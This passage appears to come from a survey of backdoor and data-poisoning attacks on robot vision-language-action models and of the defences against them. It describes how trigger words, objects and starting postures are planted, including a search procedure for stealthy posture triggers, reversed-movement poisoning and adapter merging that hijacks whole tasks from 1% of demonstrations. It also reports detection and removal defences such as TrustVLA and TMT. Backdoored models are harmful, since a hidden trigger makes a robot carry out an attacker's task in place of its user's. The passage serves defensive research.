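Li and colleagues set a harder goal for their own attack, BackdoorVLA. The attacker adds an object to the scene and the word "magic" to the instruction, then replaces the recorded movements with those of a different task. The attack succeeds only if the robot carries out that task. The robot did so in 58.4% of triggered runs on average, but in only 28.1% on the longest tasks. The word alone worked better (66.7%) than the object alone (46.2%) or both together.

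Like the backdoors from a malicious simulator, BackdoorVLA worked on a physical robot arm. The arm carried out the attacker's task in 50% of triggered trials, for example putting fried chicken in a rubbish bin when told to put a cup on a plate. Without the trigger, it completed the task it was given 60% of the time.

### The starting posture as a trigger

Changes in lighting or camera angle can make a visual trigger unreliable. *State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead used a robot arm's starting posture as the trigger, defined by the angles of its six joints. The attacker might be a technician who resets the arm during maintenance.

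A large change of posture looks suspicious, while a small one may be too hard for the model to learn. The attacker therefore searches for a change that minimises

(error on poisoned records) + (error on clean records) + (penalty for a change above a set size)

The search starts with 50 random changes. It then keeps the best, mixes and slightly alters them, and repeats this process 300 times. The attacker estimates the error with a substitute model, so they don't need access to the victim's model.

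In the poisoned recordings, the attacker reverses every movement. Random movements worked less well because they gave the model no consistent pattern to learn. With one of the models, random movements caused failure in 68% to 76% of triggered trials, compared with 89% to 92% for reversed movements, and did more harm to normal performance.

Guo and colleagues poisoned 10% of the recordings and tested five models on five tasks with a cheap physical arm. With the trigger, the arm failed in 89.5% to 98.3% of trials. Without it, the poisoned models' success rate was at most 3.7 percentage points lower than that of cleanly trained models. The paper does not report how often a clean model fails from the trigger posture, so the backdoor may not have caused all the failures with the trigger. The simulated results are less convincing, because on the longest LIBERO tasks two models failed less often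 with the trigger (43% to 46% of runs) than without it (52% to 54%).

### Whole tasks from 1% of the demonstrations

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, made robots carry out an attacker's task after poisoning only 1% of the demonstrations. In one set of tasks, this was 5 demonstrations out of 500. Their attacker also controls the further training of the model, which an attacker who only supplies data can't do. The attack has two stages:

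1. The attacker adjusts the texture, size and position of a simulated object until the unmodified model gives it more attention and predicts actions closer to those of the attacker's task.
2. The attacker trains two small sets of additional weights, one on clean demonstrations and one on poisoned ones, then merges both into the model. This prevents the far more numerous clean demonstrations from overwriting what the model learns from the poisoned ones.

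Across four models, the robot completed the attacker's task in 78.2% of triggered runs, compared with 15.5% for BackdoorVLA when retested with 1% poisoning. In a test on one model, the success rate was 20.4% with the second stage but without the adjusted object, 68.8% with the adjusted object and ordinary training, and 86.4% with the adjusted object and the second stage. An attacker who controls only the data might therefore still succeed often by adjusting the object on a similar model, but Huang and colleagues didn't test this.

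The older attacks nearly always made the arm approach the right object but failed later. With GoBA, an earlier attack that also uses an object as its trigger, the share of runs still on course fell by 49.8 percentage points between lifting the object and releasing it. With BackdoorVLA, it fell by 45 points between release and stable placement. Compounding small errors would explain this pattern.

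Two poisoned demonstrations per task were enough for a physical robot arm to complete the attacker's task in 46 of 80 triggered trials. The arm failed its original task in 72 of those trials, but even a clean model failed in 30 of 80 trials without a trigger.

The success rates in the table measure different things, so a higher number doesn't necessarily mean a stronger attack.

| Attack | Poisoned share | What counts as success | Success in simulation | Success on a physical robot | Normal performance |
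|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red patch, Kalra and colleagues | 2.31% of frames | The car presses the gas | 96.5% | Not tested | Score of 839 instead of 841 |
| Object and word, Li and colleagues | 4% of demonstrations | The robot does the attacker's task | 58.4% | 50% | 60% success on the physical robot |
| Starting posture, Guo and colleagues | 10% of demonstrations | The robot fails its own task | 43–90% | 89.5–98.3% | At most 3.7 points lower on the physical robot |
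| Adjusted object, Huang and colleagues | 1% of demonstrations, plus control of training | The robot does the attacker's task | 78.2% | 57.5% | 3.8 points lower in simulation, 2.5 on the physical robot |

### Filtering the demonstrations

Some defences try to limit the influence of bad demonstrations during training. *Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning* (Hussein, Petrik and colleagues, 2021) learns a weight for each demonstration together with the policy, to exclude adversarial demonstrations.

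*Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations* (2022) gives apparently the first guarantee for offline imitation when an attacker can change a fixed share of the state-action pairs in any way. Its learner splits the pairs into batches, calculates the average error in each, and uses the median of these averages. If 5 out of 11 batches contain altered pairs, the median still lies within the range of the clean batches. The batches have to be small, because if 1% of the pairs are altered and each is in a different batch, clean batches are in the majority only if there are fewer than 50 pairs per batch.

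Like the guaranteed scores for offline learners, this guarantee presumably doesn't rule out a backdoor. A clean-label attack also contains no wrong actions to filter out. Certified voting over partitions of a dataset could protect a cloned policy too, but splitting 200 demonstrations among 50 policies would leave only four for each.

### Catching the trigger in use

Simple defences against VLA backdoors have mostly failed. When Li and colleagues added noise to the images, BackdoorVLA still succeeded about 75% of the time on one model. Adding a protective sentence to the instructions reduced the attack's success rate to zero, but the robot then failed all its normal tasks too. Compressing images or removing some of the network's neurons did little against the posture trigger. Further training on clean demonstrations reduced the success rate of Huang and colleagues' attack only from 86.4% to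 73.4%, and lowered normal performance by 5 percentage points.

Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TrustVLA*, had more success by monitoring the network's internal activity. They found that a visual trigger makes the network's uncertainty nearly uniform across the image, whereas it normally varies from one part to another. Their defence works as follows:

1. It compares the pattern of uncertainty with that of a small set of clean runs and flags unusual images.
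2. It covers small areas that receive unusual attention in the later layers, and checks which one restores the normal pattern when covered.
3. It fills in that area from its surroundings before the robot acts on the image.

Without a defence, BadVLA's trigger eliminated all of the robot's successes. With the defence, the trigger eliminated 7% of successes on average, and 2,000 clean runs produced no false alarms. On a physical robot, two tasks succeeded 17 and 28 times out of 30 without the trigger, once each with it, and 15 and 24 times with both the trigger and the defence. The defence works only if the trigger occupies a small area of the image, and Fu and colleagues do not claim that it protects against non-visual triggers or attackers who adapt to it. They prove a theorem about recovery only for a simplified model of the network.

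Attacks that redirect the robot are harder to detect, because each movement may look normal on its own. *TMT* (2026) tests detectors on tasks for which they had no examples of normal behaviour. Against GoBA, TrustVLA's detector flagged 18% of triggered runs but 51% of normal ones. A new detector, which also checks how the network's activity changes from one layer to the next, flagged 83% of triggered runs and 9% of normal ones. But it selects the layer to monitor only after a confirmed attack on a familiar task, so these results apply only if the defender has already caught the backdoor once.

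*TMT* also describes a way to remove a backdoor once the defender knows the trigger. The defender pairs images of the same scene with and without the trigger, and trains the poisoned model to output its own normal action for both. In early tests with three backdoors, this raised success at the original task with the trigger present from almost zero to between 92% and 96%.
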